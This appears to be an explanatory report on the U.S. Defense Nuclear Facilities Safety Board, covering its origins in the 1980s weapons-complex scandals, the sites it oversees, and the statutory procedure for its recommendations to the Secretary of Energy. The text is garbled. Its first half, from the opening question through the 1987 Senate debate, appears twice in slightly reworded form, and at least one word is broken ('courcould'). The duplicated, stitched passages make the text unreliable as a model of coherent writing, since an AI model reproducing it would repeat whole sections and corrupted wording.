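# The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board and its power to recommend

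## What is the board, and why did Congress create it?

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is an independent U.S. agency that oversees safety at the sites where the Department of Energy (DOE) builds, maintains and dismantles nuclear weapons and stores the waste from making them. Congress created it in 1988, and it began work in October 1989. The board has up to five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, and a small technical staff. It can publish recommendations, which are formal advice to the Secretary of Energy, the head of DOE. The Secretary may reject a recommendation but has to answer it. The board cannot write regulations, grant licenses, levy fines or close a plant.

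The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every commercial reactor in the country and can suspend a license. But Congress settled for an advisory board at the weapons sites, mostly because of who had been in charge of them since 1942 and an argument in the Senate in the autumn of 1987.

### The weapons complex and its hazards

DOE owns the weapons sites, and contractors run them. The Army set that pattern during the Second World War, when the Manhattan Project, the secret program that built the first atomic bombs, hired private companies to operate government factories. DOE also writes the nuclear safety rules for the sites and enforces them on its contractors. In the statute, Congress described the Secretary of Energy as "operator and regulator" of the facilities. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), a set of DOE slides, repeats the phrase. Within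 DOE, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) builds and maintains the weapons, and the Office of Environmental Management deals with old plants and waste.

At its peak the complex had some 16 major installations in about a dozen states, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Offenhauer 2009), a Library of Congress history and the fullest account of the board's origins. The board commissioned the history, and its tone about the board is admiring, but for the 1980s it relies heavily on congressional hearings and committee reports. The Hanford Site in Washington State alone covers nearly 600 square miles, and its nine reactors made 64 metric tons of plutonium over 40 years.

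How dangerous a building is depends heavily on what people do with the nuclear material inside, as well as on how much there is. Plutonium metal can catch fire, and the smoke carries particles that do lasting damage if inhaled. In 1969, a fire in a plutonium building at Rocky Flats, a weapons plant in Colorado, raised the exposure of workers and nearby residents. If too much plutonium or enriched uranium collects in one place, such as residue in a pipe, it can start an accidental chain reaction, and the burst of radiation can kill anyone standing beside it. Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that raises the yield of thermonuclear weapons, is a gas and therefore hard to contain, and readily turns into radioactive water that the body absorbs. At the Pantex Plant in Texas, technicians assemble and take apart warheads in which high explosive sits next to nuclear material. An accident with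 the explosive could scatter the plutonium or, in the worst case, cause a nuclear detonation.

The waste is also hazardous. Chemical reactions in Hanford's underground tanks give off hydrogen, which can explode if the ventilation fails. In 1957 a waste tank exploded at Mayak, a Soviet weapons site, contaminating several hundred square miles and forcing the evacuation of 11,000 people.

DOE controls these hazards at each facility through a safety basis. The contractor works out what could go wrong (a fire, a spill, an earthquake, a dropped container), estimates the harm, and names the controls that will prevent or limit each accident. A control might be a sprinkler system, a ventilation filter, or a cap on how much plutonium one room may hold. A DOE official approves the analysis and controls, and the contractor must then operate within them. If the analysis leaves out an accident, nobody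 assigns a control to it, so an omission can matter as much as a broken pump. The board's most recent recommendation concerned such omissions, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. The board found that the safety document for moving radioactive material around Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico lacked adequate controls and did not analyze accidents such as a vehicle going off a steep cliff.

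### How the complex came to police itself

The Manhattan Project's leaders managed safety on the advice of their own scientists and contractors, with no outside check. In 1946 Congress transferred the weapons complex to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, and made it responsible for both producing weapons and protecting people from the hazards of producing them. The commission set up expert safety panels but was free to ignore their advice. In 1948 one panel warned that disposing of contaminated waste in tanks, in burial grounds or at sea would present "the gravest of problems" if it continued for decades, as it did.

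Regulation of civilian and military nuclear facilities diverged in 1954, when Congress let private companies own reactors and required each company to hold a license. To grant or refuse licenses defensibly, the commission needed written, measurable standards and a larger staff to check that companies met them. The public could demand hearings, and courts could review the commission's decisions. Congress set up no such system for the government's own plants, where the commission's staff wrote safety orders into contracts without public notice. Contractors tended to treat these orders as goals rather than requirements. The commission could in theory cancel the contract of a firm that ignored them, but it depended on the same firms for its plutonium.

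Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because it believed one agency should not both promote and regulate nuclear power. It made the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission responsible for regulating civilian plants. On the weapons side, a single agency continued to handle both production and safety, and from 1977 that agency was the Department of Energy.

The gap widened after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power plant in 1979. The NRC stationed inspectors at every licensed site and pushed the industry to train operators better. DOE commissioned a review of its own reactors, led by John Crawford, who later sat on the first board. His committee reported in 1981 that DOE had not updated its policies to match the NRC's new requirements and lagged behind the commercial industry in setting uniform operator training requirements. Plants also put off maintenance and upgrades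 to meet production targets during the weapons buildup that began under President Carter and grew under President Reagan.

### The scandals of the 1980s

DOE lost part of its autonomy in court. Documents made public in 1983 showed that 2.4 million pounds of mercury had escaped from the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee. Environmental groups sued. DOE argued that the Atomic Energy Act exempted it from hazardous-waste law, but in 1984 a federal judge ruled that the law applied to the plant. The ruling gave environmental regulators authority over the plant's hazardous waste, but DOE remained responsible for nuclear safety.

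Fernald, a uranium-processing plant in Ohio, shut down in December 1984 after DOE disclosed that the plant had released excessive uranium dust through its ventilation. Senator John Glenn of Ohio held hearings, which revealed that more than 230 tons of radioactive material had leaked into the Greater Miami River valley over three decades, and that nobody could document the whereabouts of another 337 tons of uranium hexafluoride. Prompted by Glenn and others, GAO also produced 21 reports on the complex between 1979 and 1987. A recurring conclusion was that DOE would keep putting production ahead of its internal safety oversight whenever the budget forced a choice.

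After an internal report called DOE's safety and environmental work "a disgrace," Secretary John Herrington, who took office in 1985, created a new assistant secretary responsible for that work. But the new office still reported to Herrington, who also had to produce the weapons.

The explosion at the Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine on April 26, 1986, made the safety of DOE's nuclear facilities a concern for all of Congress, not only specialists. It also raised concern about Hanford's N-reactor, which, like Chernobyl's, used graphite, a material that can burn. Herrington asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine DOE's production reactors. The study, published in October 1987, found that they were not unstable in the way that Chernobyl's was, but it sharply criticized nearly everything else. The reactors were aging, they had filters instead of the containment buildings used at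 civilian plants, and nobody understood well how they would behave in some severe accidents. DOE had relied "almost entirely on its contractors" to find safety problems and propose remedies, partly because its own staff knew less than the contractors' staff did.

The most damaging finding was that between 1979 and 1986, four reactors at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina ran at power levels well above what their emergency cooling systems could have handled in an accident. DOE began to cut the power only in late 1986, under pressure from the Academy's reviewers and a Senate committee.

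Offenhauer's account focuses largely on officials, auditors and senators. *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), a notice for a briefing by the Arms Control Association, which campaigns on nuclear weapons policy, gives more of the credit to workers and residents who pressed for change. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since a citizens' lawsuit first brought outside law into Y-12.

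### Outside licensing or advice

By May 1987 even DOE conceded that it needed some permanent, independent body to oversee it. Congress then had to decide how much power that body should have.

One House bill would have put the weapons plants under the NRC. Environmental advocates supported this, including Dan Reicher of the Natural Resources Defense Council and Robert Alvarez, an activist who had joined Glenn's staff. The NRC did not want this responsibility. Its representatives cited a lack of resources, said that production reactors and processing plants differed technically from power stations, and wanted to keep civilian and military uses of nuclear energy separate. Representative Norman Dicks of Washington proposed a new agency under a single administrator, who could limit radioactive emissions and suspend work at a facility if the public was not reasonably protected.

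Glenn's own bill, S. 1085, was milder. It called for a board of three experts who could investigate, subpoena witnesses and publish recommendations, but could not set standards or stop operations. Its strongest clause, at least as the bill's critics read it, would have required the Secretary to get the president's agreement before refusing certain recommendations.

DOE, the Defense Department and many on the Senate Armed Services Committee, which had jurisdiction over the weapons sites, thought this went too far. They worried first about tritium, which decays by about 5 percent a year, so warheads need regular refills. The only reactors that made it were the troubled ones at Savannah River, and a safety body that kept them closed would, in the phrase of the time, be "unilaterally disarming" the country. They also feared that Glenn's loose wording would treat a trivial leak like a catastrophe,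 and that opponents of nuclear weapons would sue to make the board use its full mandate. And they thought the Secretary should decide whether to spend money on repairing old plants or building new ones.

DOE's defenders added that its safety record was good, regardless of its environmental record, and cited rates of accidents, injuries and lost workdays. This was a weak argument because such figures are little help in estimating the odds of a rare and severe accident, which was the concern in the findings about Savannah River's cooling systems.

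DOE's Under Secretary, Joseph Salgado, argued that publicity would be as effective as a veto. If the board's advice was public and the Secretary had to respond by a deadline, no Secretary could quietly ignore it. Past experience supported the advocates of stronger powers. In the late 1950s the government's own reactor safety committee had called containment "essential" for the N-reactor, which DOE's predecessor then built without it. A 1966 report urging major safety reforms stayed out of public view for 21 years. Salgado could fairly reply that those panels had worked in private and nobody had been required to answer them. Glenn countered that much of what the board and DOE discussed would be classified, so the public would never see it. I think that was the strongest point made in the hearings, and the law never really resolved it.

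## What is the board, and why did Congress create it?

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is an independent U.S. government agency that oversees safety at the sites where the Department of Energy (DOE) builds, maintains and dismantles nuclear weapons and stores the waste from making them. Congress created it in 1988, and it began work in October 1989. By law, it has up to five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, and a small technical staff. The board can publish recommendations, which are formal advice to the Secretary of Energy, the head of DOE. The Secretary may reject a recommendation but has to answer it. The board does not write regulations, grant licenses or levy fines, and it cannot close a plant.

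The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every commercial reactor in the country and can suspend a license. At the weapons sites, Congress gave the board power to recommend changes but not to order them, mostly because of who had been in charge of the sites since 1942 and an argument in the Senate in the fall of 1987.

### The weapons complex and its hazards

DOE owns the weapons sites, and contractors run them. This arrangement dates from the Second World War, when the Army's Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, hired private companies to operate government factories. DOE also writes the nuclear safety rules for the sites and enforces them on its own contractors. Congress described the Secretary in the statute as the "operator and regulator" of the facilities, and *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), a set of DOE slides, repeats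 the phrase. Within DOE, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) builds and maintains the weapons, and the Office of Environmental Management handles old plants and waste.

At its peak the complex had some 16 major installations in a dozen or so states, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Offenhauer 2009), a Library of Congress history that covers the board's origins in detail. The board commissioned the history, and its tone is admiring, but its account of the 1980s relies heavily on congressional hearings and committee reports. The Hanford Site in Washington State alone covers nearly 600 square miles, and its nine reactors made 64 metric tons of plutonium over 40 years.

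How dangerous a building is depends on both how much nuclear material it holds and what people are doing with it. Plutonium metal can catch fire, and inhaling particles from the smoke does lasting damage. In 1969 a fire in a plutonium building at Rocky Flats, a weapons plant in Colorado, raised the radiation exposure of workers and people living nearby. If too much plutonium or enriched uranium collects in one place, for example as residue in a pipe, it can start an accidental chain reaction, and the burst of radiation can kill anyone standing beside it. Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that raises the yield of thermonuclear weapons, is hard to contain because it is a gas, and it can turn into radioactive water that the body absorbs. At the Pantex Plant in Texas, technicians assemble and take apart warheads in which high explosive sits next to nuclear material. An accident with the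 explosive could scatter the plutonium or, in the worst case, cause a nuclear detonation.

Chemical reactions in Hanford's waste storage tanks give off hydrogen, which can explode if the ventilation fails. In 1957 a waste tank exploded at Mayak, a Soviet weapons site, contaminating several hundred square miles and forcing the evacuation of 11,000 people.

DOE controls these hazards through a safety basis for each facility. The contractor works out what could go wrong (a fire, a spill, an earthquake, a dropped container), estimates the harm, and names the controls that will prevent or limit each accident. A control might be a sprinkler system, a ventilation filter, or a cap on how much plutonium one room may hold. A DOE official approves the analysis and controls, and the contractor must then operate within them. If the contractor leaves an accident out of the analysis, nobody assigns a control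 to it, so an omission can matter as much as an equipment failure.

In January 2024, the board issued a recommendation because it found that Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico was not analyzing accidents, such as a vehicle going off a steep cliff, that could happen while moving radioactive material around the site. The board also found that the safety document for this work lacked adequate controls. The Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, describes the case in its review *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025).

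### How the complex came to police itself

The Manhattan Project's leaders managed safety on the advice of their own scientists and contractors, with no outside oversight. In 1946 Congress transferred the nuclear weapons complex to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, and made it responsible for both producing weapons and protecting people from the hazards of producing them. The commission set up expert safety panels but was free to ignore their advice. In 1948 one panel warned that disposing of contaminated waste in tanks, in burial grounds or at sea would present "the gravest of problems" if it continued for decades, as it did.

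Regulation of civilian and military nuclear plants diverged in 1954, when Congress let private companies own reactors and required each commercial plant to have a license. To defend its licensing decisions, the commission needed written, measurable standards and a larger staff to check that plants met them. Members of the public could demand hearings, and courcould review the decisions. Congress set up no such scheme for the government's own plants, where the commission's staff wrote safety orders into contracts without public notice and contractors tended to treat the orders as goals to work toward. The commission could in theory cancel the contract of a firm that ignored the orders, but it depended on the same firms for its plutonium.

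Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because it believed that one agency should not both promote and regulate nuclear power. It gave the regulation of civilian plants to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But it left a single agency responsible for both producing nuclear weapons and overseeing the safety of that work, and from 1977 that agency was the Department of Energy.

The safety gap between DOE and the commercial nuclear industry widened after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power plant in 1979. The NRC stationed inspectors at every licensed site and pushed the industry to train operators better. DOE commissioned a review of its own reactors, led by John Crawford, who later sat on the first board. His committee reported in 1981 that DOE had not updated its policies to match the NRC's new requirements and lagged behind the commercial industry in setting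 uniform rules for training operators. By then a weapons buildup had begun under President Carter, and it grew under President Reagan. Plants put off maintenance and upgrades to keep up production.

### The scandals of the 1980s

DOE lost part of its autonomy in court. Documents that became public in 1983 showed that the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee had discharged 2.4 million pounds of mercury. Environmental activists sued, and DOE argued that the Atomic Energy Act exempted it from hazardous-waste law. In 1984 a federal judge ruled that the law applied to the plant. The ruling subjected the plant to outside environmental regulation but left DOE in charge of nuclear safety.

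Fernald, a uranium-processing plant in Ohio, shut down in December 1984 after DOE disclosed that the plant had released excessive uranium dust through its ventilation. Hearings held by Senator John Glenn of Ohio revealed that more than 230 tons of radioactive material had leaked into the Greater Miami River valley over three decades, and that nobody could account for another 337 tons of uranium hexafluoride. Glenn and others also asked GAO to investigate the complex, and it produced 21 reports between 1979 and 1987. In them, GAO consistently warned that DOE would keep putting production ahead of safety oversight whenever the budget forced a choice.

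Secretary of Energy John Herrington, who took office in 1985, received a report that called the department's safety and environmental work "a disgrace," and he responded by creating a new assistant secretary to take charge of it. But the new office still reported to the secretary, who was also responsible for producing nuclear weapons.

The explosion at the Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine on April 26, 1986, pushed Congress to act. It also raised concerns about Hanford's N-reactor, which, like Chernobyl's, used graphite, a material that can burn. Energy Secretary John Herrington asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine DOE's production reactors. The study, published in October 1987, found that they were not inherently unstable in the way that Chernobyl was. But it also found that they were aging, that they had filters instead of the containment buildings used at civilian plants,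 and that there were large gaps in knowledge of how they would behave in some severe accidents. DOE had relied "almost entirely on its contractors" to find safety problems and propose remedies, partly because its own staff had less technical experience than the contractors' staff.

Perhaps the most damaging finding was that four reactors at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina had run between 1979 and 1986 at power levels well above what their emergency cooling systems could have handled in an accident. DOE began to cut the power only in late 1986, under pressure from the Academy's reviewers and a Senate committee.

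Offenhauer's account focuses largely on officials, auditors and senators. The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), a short notice for a briefing by an advocacy group, gives more of the credit to workers and citizens who pressed for change. The two accounts are largely compatible, since the activists' lawsuit first brought Y-12 under outside law.

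### Outside licensing or advice

By May 1987 even DOE conceded that it needed some permanent, independent body to oversee it. Congress then had to decide how much power that body should have.

One House bill would have put the weapons plants under the NRC. Environmental advocates, including Dan Reicher of the Natural Resources Defense Council and Robert Alvarez, an activist who had joined Glenn's staff, favored this. The NRC did not want the job. Its representatives said that it lacked the resources and that production reactors and processing plants differed technically from power stations. They also wanted to keep civilian and military uses of nuclear energy separate. Representative Norman Dicks of Washington proposed a new agency whose single administrator could set limits on radioactive emissions and suspend work at a facility if the public lacked reasonable protection.

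Glenn's own bill, S. 1085, was milder. It called for a board of three experts who could investigate, subpoena witnesses and publish recommendations but could not set standards or stop operations. Its strongest provision, at least as the bill's critics read it, required the Secretary to get the president's agreement before refusing some recommendations.

DOE, the Defense Department and many on the Senate Armed Services Committee, which had jurisdiction over the weapons sites, thought this went too far. One worry was the supply of tritium, which decays by about 5 percent a year, so warheads need regular refills. The only reactors that made it were the troubled ones at Savannah River, and without new supplies the country would, in the phrase of the time, be "unilaterally disarming." The critics also feared that Glenn's loose wording would put a trivial leak on a par with a catastrophe, and that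 opponents of nuclear weapons would sue to make the board use its full mandate. And they thought the Secretary should decide whether to spend money on repairing old plants or building new ones.

DOE's defenders also argued that its safety record was good, whatever its environmental record, and cited rates of accidents, injuries and lost workdays. This argument was weak because such rates are a poor guide to the odds of a rare, severe accident, which was the risk at issue in the findings about Savannah River's cooling systems.

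Joseph Salgado, the Under Secretary of Energy, argued that publicity would serve the same purpose as a veto. He reasoned that no Secretary could quietly ignore the board's advice if it was public and required a response by a deadline. History gave some support to advocates of stronger powers. In the late 1950s the government's own reactor safety committee had called containment "essential" for the N-reactor, and the Atomic Energy Commission built the reactor without it. A 1966 report urging major safety reforms stayed out of public view for 21 years. Salgado could fairly reply that nobody had been obliged to answer those earlier panels. Glenn objected that much of what the board and DOE had to discuss would be classified, so the public would never see it. That was probably the best argument against relying on publicity, and the final law did little to address it.

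### The compromise

The Armed Services Committee rewrote Glenn's bill, and a version close to the committee's became part of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1989, which Reagan signed on September 29, 1988. The act created a board of five "respected experts in the field of nuclear safety," no more than three from one party. Members serve staggered five-year terms and choose what to investigate. They can inspect sites, hold hearings and issue subpoenas, and Congress required DOE and its contractors to give them ready access to facilities, people and information.

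Critics of the board won several limits on its authority. Its recommendations must serve "adequate protection" of public health and safety, a standard the committee took from the NRC. That standard requires reasonable assurance that a facility will not endanger the public, but not perfect safety. The board must also consider whether its advice is technically and economically feasible. Neither its actions nor its failure to act in reviewing the design of a new facility may delay construction. Other regulators kept responsibility for most environmental cleanup. The president becomes involved only when the board finds an imminent or severe threat, or when the Secretary finds that budgets or stockpile needs make a recommendation impracticable. An ordinary refusal by the Secretary goes back to the board and then to Congress.

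Glenn called the result "a scaled-down version of my proposal." Partly to reassure him and his allies, Congress required a review, after five years, of whether the board needed stronger powers.

The day after Reagan signed the act, a joint hearing released a 1985 memo by Du Pont, the contractor at Savannah River, describing 30 serious accidents at the reactors there. In the last three months of Reagan's presidency, the *New York Times* ran 85 articles on DOE's troubles, 39 of them on the front page. Congress might not have settled for an advisory board had the memo come out a year earlier, but there is no way to know. In 1989 Representative David Skaggs of Colorado drafted an amendment to give the board enforcement powers, and a House subcommittee debated it. Proposals for a regulator with binding powers have come back since.

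### What the board covers, and how big it is

The board's reach depends on the legal term "defense nuclear facility," which covers two things. One is a production or utilization facility (roughly, a plant that makes nuclear material in significant quantities or puts it to use) that is under the Secretary's control and operates for national security purposes. The other is a nuclear waste storage facility under the Secretary's control. Congress excluded:

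- the Navy's nuclear propulsion program;
- facilities and activities involved in transporting nuclear explosives or nuclear material;
- facilities that do no atomic energy defense work;
- facilities of the United States Enrichment Corporation, now called Centrus;
- waste facilities that DOE develops under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 and the NRC licenses, such as the proposed repository at Yucca Mountain.

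In practice, the transport exclusion does not seem to cover movements within a site, since DOE accepted the board's Los Alamos recommendation and is carrying out a plan in response.

GAO counts about 100 defense nuclear facilities at 10 active sites. The Department of Energy (2026) lists 11 sites in its latest annual report to Congress on the board, apparently because it counts Y-12 and the neighboring Oak Ridge cleanup separately.

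| Site | State | Main role | Responsible DOE office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford | Washington | Former plutonium production; tank waste | Environmental Management, Science |
| Savannah River | South Carolina | Tritium, plutonium, waste | NNSA, Environmental Management |
| Los Alamos | New Mexico | Weapons design, plutonium parts | NNSA, Environmental Management |
| Lawrence Livermore | California | Weapons design | NNSA |
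| Sandia | New Mexico | Weapons research and engineering | NNSA |
| Pantex | Texas | Warhead assembly and dismantlement | NNSA |
| Y-12 | Tennessee | Uranium components | NNSA |
| Oak Ridge | Tennessee | Cleanup | Environmental Management |
| Nevada National Security Site | Nevada | Former nuclear test site | NNSA, Environmental Management |
| Idaho Cleanup Project | Idaho | Waste treatment | Environmental Management |
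| Waste Isolation Pilot Plant | New Mexico | Underground waste disposal | Environmental Management |

The board is small. GAO put its workforce at about 110 in June 2025, with some 65 percent in technical jobs and resident inspectors at Hanford, Los Alamos, Pantex, Savannah River and Oak Ridge. Congress gave it $42 million for fiscal 2026, $3 million less than the White House had requested, according to ExchangeMonitor's trade-press report *White House again seeking $45 million for DNFSB* (2026). The fiscal 2027 request is again $45 million, with the equivalent of 120 full-time staff, according to DNFSB's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026). The Department of Energy's *Budget in Brief* for the same year requests $32.80 billion for NNSA and $8.18 billion for Environmental Management, the two offices responsible for nearly all the facilities the board oversees. The board's request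 is about $1.10 for every $1,000 requested for those offices.

The board itself has shrunk further than its staff. In August 2025 GAO found two of the five seats filled, with one of those terms due to end that October. A year later *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), a post on the campaigning website nuclear-news, put the number at one, consistent with GAO's dates.

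## What powers does the board have, and what must the Secretary do with a recommendation?

Congress set out the board's powers in *The Public Health and Welfare*, the title of the U.S. Code that also contains the Atomic Energy Act. The Secretary of Energy nearly always makes the final decision on a recommendation, but must answer each one by a fixed date, write a plan for any part he or she accepts, and explain to Congress any final refusal.

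### The board's functions and the test for a recommendation

When Congress revised the law in January 2013, it put a mission statement ahead of the list of the board's functions. The mission is to give the Secretary "independent analysis, advice, and recommendations" to inform the Secretary as operator and regulator of the facilities. The statement gave the board no new power and made clear that DOE is responsible for protecting people. Congress also stipulated that the 2013 changes should not be read as lowering nuclear safety standards. In December 2019 it added to the mission the health and safety of employees and contractors, who are usually the first people in danger when something goes wrong inside a plutonium building.

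The board has five functions. It reviews DOE's safety standards and checks how well each site follows them, from design to decommissioning. It investigates any event or practice that it judges has harmed or might harm public health and safety. It may analyze design and operating data, including the analyses behind a facility's safety basis. It reviews the design of each new facility before construction starts and then monitors construction, though it cannot delay either. It also makes recommendations, which can concern one plant, a department-wide standard or a question that needs more research.

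Congress also requires the board's investigations to determine whether DOE is following its own standards at the facility, what the event implies for those standards, and whether it is connected to events at other sites. An investigation of a spill in one building can therefore lead the board to recommend rewriting a rule that applies to all facilities.

In 1991 Congress removed the safety of atomic weapons themselves from the board's functions, but left it access to any weapons information it needs for its other work. At Pantex, the board can press DOE about the special tooling that holds a warhead while technicians take it apart, and has done so, but the safety of the warhead's design is outside its authority.

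The board may recommend only measures that it "determines" are necessary to ensure adequate protection of public health and safety. It makes this judgment itself and does not have to prove its case to a court or another agency before it publishes. It must consider whether the measures are technically and economically feasible, and since 2013 it must also "specifically assess risk (whenever sufficient data exists)." Because the board only has to consider feasibility, it can recommend an expensive repair as long as it has weighed the expense. The condition about data also gives it discretion, because good statistics on rare accidents at one-of-a-kind plants are hard to come by. The board's *Frequently Asked Questions* still use the pre-2013 wording, without the risk clause, and omit the draft stage that Congress added that year.

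### The procedure, step by step

At least 30 days before issuing a recommendation, the board must privately send the Secretary a draft with its findings, supporting data and analyses. The Secretary has 30 days to comment. The board may allow more time on request, and Congress set no limit on how much. The board may then issue the recommendation and may ignore the comments.

Before 2013 the board had no legal duty to show DOE a draft recommendation. Now that it does, DOE can correct factual mistakes before the board publishes them, which is useful to both sides. The requirement also adds a month or more to every recommendation and lets DOE argue for softer wording out of public view. Congress partly offset this secrecy by requiring the board to publish "any related correspondence from the Secretary" with the final text, which seems to cover the Secretary's comments on the draft. The board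 does not have to publish the draft itself, so outsiders may be able to read DOE's objections but not the wording DOE objected to. Congress does not appear to have changed the procedure since 2013, based on a copy of the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* last checked on August 6, 2026.

The board must then "promptly" put the final recommendation in DOE's public reading rooms and in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official notices. Anyone may comment for 30 days, and the board sends the Secretary copies of the comments.

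Within 45 days after a recommendation is published in the Federal Register, the Secretary must tell the board in writing whether he or she accepts or rejects it, in whole or in part. The response must also describe what DOE will do and give the Secretary's views. The board can extend the deadline by up to 45 days. The Secretary also publishes the response, and a second 30-day comment period follows. The board may hold hearings on both the recommendation and the response. If the Secretary misses the deadline, the U.S. Code does not treat the lapse as either acceptance or rejection.

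If the Secretary accepts a recommendation, DOE has to write an implementation plan and send it to the board within 90 days of publishing the decision. The Secretary can take another 45 days by notifying the board and six congressional committees of the reasons for the delay and the work under way. The six are the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, and the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources. The plan lists the actions DOE promises to take, and DOE sends the board evidence as it completes each one. The plan for transport at Los Alamos, for example, has six deliverables. The Secretary may start work before the plan is ready. The board has no legal power to approve or amend the plan.

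DOE then has one year to carry out the whole plan. If it needs longer, the Secretary must report the reason and the expected completion date to the same six committees. Congress evidently meant this as an exception, but DOE told Congress in May 2026 that a plan usually takes more than a year because the problems are large and technically complex. DOE now covers the overdue plans in the annual report it already has to send Congress, which also includes shipment totals and lists of site visits.

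If the Secretary rejects any part of a recommendation, the board must either reaffirm or revise it, with no deadline for doing so. Once the board notifies the Secretary of its choice, the Secretary has 30 days to reconsider and make a final decision. The Secretary must publish that decision and the reasoning behind it in the Federal Register and send both in a written report to the six committees. There is no further round, even if the board has revised its recommendation. Until 2013 the report went to two Senate committees and the Speaker of the House. The change added both chambers' energy committees.

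One exchange between the board and DOE, in a dispute over DOE's safety analysis rules, took about eight months. The board issued its recommendation on October 29, 2010, and DOE responded on February 28, 2011. The board reaffirmed its position on April 27, and DOE published its *DOE Final Decision in Response to Recommendation 2010–1* (2011) that June.

### One recommendation, two outcomes

Suppose a board with no vacancies finds a weak point in a plutonium building's fire protection. The building's safety basis relies on sprinklers to control a fire, but the tank that feeds them would collapse in a strong earthquake, when a fire is also more likely to start. The board wants DOE to strengthen the tank and, until that is done, to cap the amount of plutonium in the building. This example is invented, and its dates follow the statutory limits with no extensions.

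| Step | Limit | If the Secretary accepts | If the Secretary refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board sends draft | 30 days or more before the final text | January 4, 2027 | January 4, 2027 |
| Secretary's comments due | 30 days | February 3 | February 3 |
| Board sends final recommendation | After the comment period | February 9 | February 9 |
| Board publishes it in the Federal Register | "Promptly" | February 16 | February 16 |
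| Public comments close | 30 days | March 18 | March 18 |
| Secretary answers | 45 days | April 2 | April 2 |
| Board reaffirms or revises | None | | May 3 |
| Secretary's final decision | 30 days | | June 2 |
| Implementation plan due | 90 days | July 1 | |
| Plan complete | One year | July 1, 2028 | |

In the first version, DOE points out at the draft stage that the board has the tank's capacity wrong, and the board corrects the figure. The Secretary accepts on April 2. In the plan that reaches the board on July 1, DOE promises the plutonium cap by September, an engineering design by the following spring and a rebuilt tank in 2029, which already misses the one-year target. In the summer of 2028 DOE tells the six committees that design and contracting need more time and gives a new date. Everyone has followed the law, but an earthquake that summer would still bring down the tank. The cap,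 which is the cheaper and faster half of the remedy, is in place, though DOE could have imposed it in February without waiting for the plan.

Extensions of 45 days for the answer and 45 for the plan would move the answer to May 17, the plan to September 29, and the target for completion to September 29, 2028.

In the second version, the Secretary replies on April 2 that a strong earthquake is too unlikely to justify the cost and that DOE would rather save the money for a new building. The board studies the argument, finds it unconvincing and reaffirms its recommendation on May 3. On June 2 the Secretary refuses again, publishes the reasons and reports to Congress, which ends the procedure 149 days after the draft. The tank and the amount of plutonium stay the same. The board can still write letters about the tank, hold a hearing, order DOE to report on it every year or issue a new recommendation,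 but it cannot make DOE rebuild it. If the Secretary instead accepted only the cap on June 2, a plan for that part would be due on August 31.

Every document that DOE owes before the completion date has a deadline in days, but the Secretary can miss the target for completing the work by explaining why. The board has no such deadline for issuing, publishing or reaffirming a recommendation.

### Threats that go to the president, and shortages of money

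Congress set a different procedure for any recommendation that the board determines relates to "an imminent or severe threat to public health and safety." There is no draft stage, comment period or 45-day answer. The board sends the recommendation to the Secretary of Energy and the president at the same time, with a copy to the Secretary of Defense for information. The Secretary of Energy gives the president his or her own recommendation, and the president decides. Once the president has received the board's recommendation, the board promptly makes it public and sends it to the six committees. The president must promptly notify the committees of the decision and the reasons for it.

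The board can take this route without anyone's permission. The threat can be either imminent or severe, so a grave hazard that might take years to cause an accident could qualify. The president does not have to act within a set number of days, even though the procedure is meant for emergencies. The president, who appointed the Secretary, can also side with DOE, and the board then has no higher official to turn to.

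In the hypothetical case, the board would have had to judge whether a weak tank in an earthquake zone was a severe threat or an ordinary defect. Calling it severe would put the question before the president within days. But if the board did this often, its warnings would probably be taken less seriously.

A recommendation also goes to the president if the Secretary determines that budgets make it impracticable, or that carrying it out would affect DOE's ability to meet the year's requirements for the nuclear stockpile. The Secretary must then send the president and the six committees a report with the recommendation and that determination. The president receives the report but has no decision to make under this provision, a weaker role than the sign-off that critics read into Senator Glenn's original bill.

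This provision can also undo an acceptance, because Congress made the one-year duty subject to it. A Secretary can accept a recommendation in April, write a plan in July and tell the president the next spring that there is no money to finish. The board cannot review that claim, but the committees that receive the report include the ones that write DOE's budget, and they could provide the missing money.

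### Reporting requirements and letters

The board does most of its work with the Department of Energy (DOE) through information requests, meetings and reporting requirements rather than recommendations. In fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025, DOE recorded no new recommendation, but it answered 181 of the board's requests for information with more than 3,000 documents, took part in 12 meetings or briefings with the board, and completed its responses to 13 reporting requirements.

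A reporting requirement is a letter that obliges DOE to report to the board or brief it on a safety matter. Under the U.S. Code, these requirements "shall be binding upon the Secretary," and the board can use them to request classified information. So the Secretary can refuse a recommendation but cannot lawfully refuse to supply a report. The board sets the deadline. In one case it gave DOE 60 days to report on the risks of delays DOE had proposed in the fifth revision of its plan for a 2001 recommendation, according to the board's *Board Issues a Reporting Requirement for a Report from DOE*. In October 2025, when the board was about to be left with a single member, the departing acting chairman delegated to the staff the authority to issue reporting requirements, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*.

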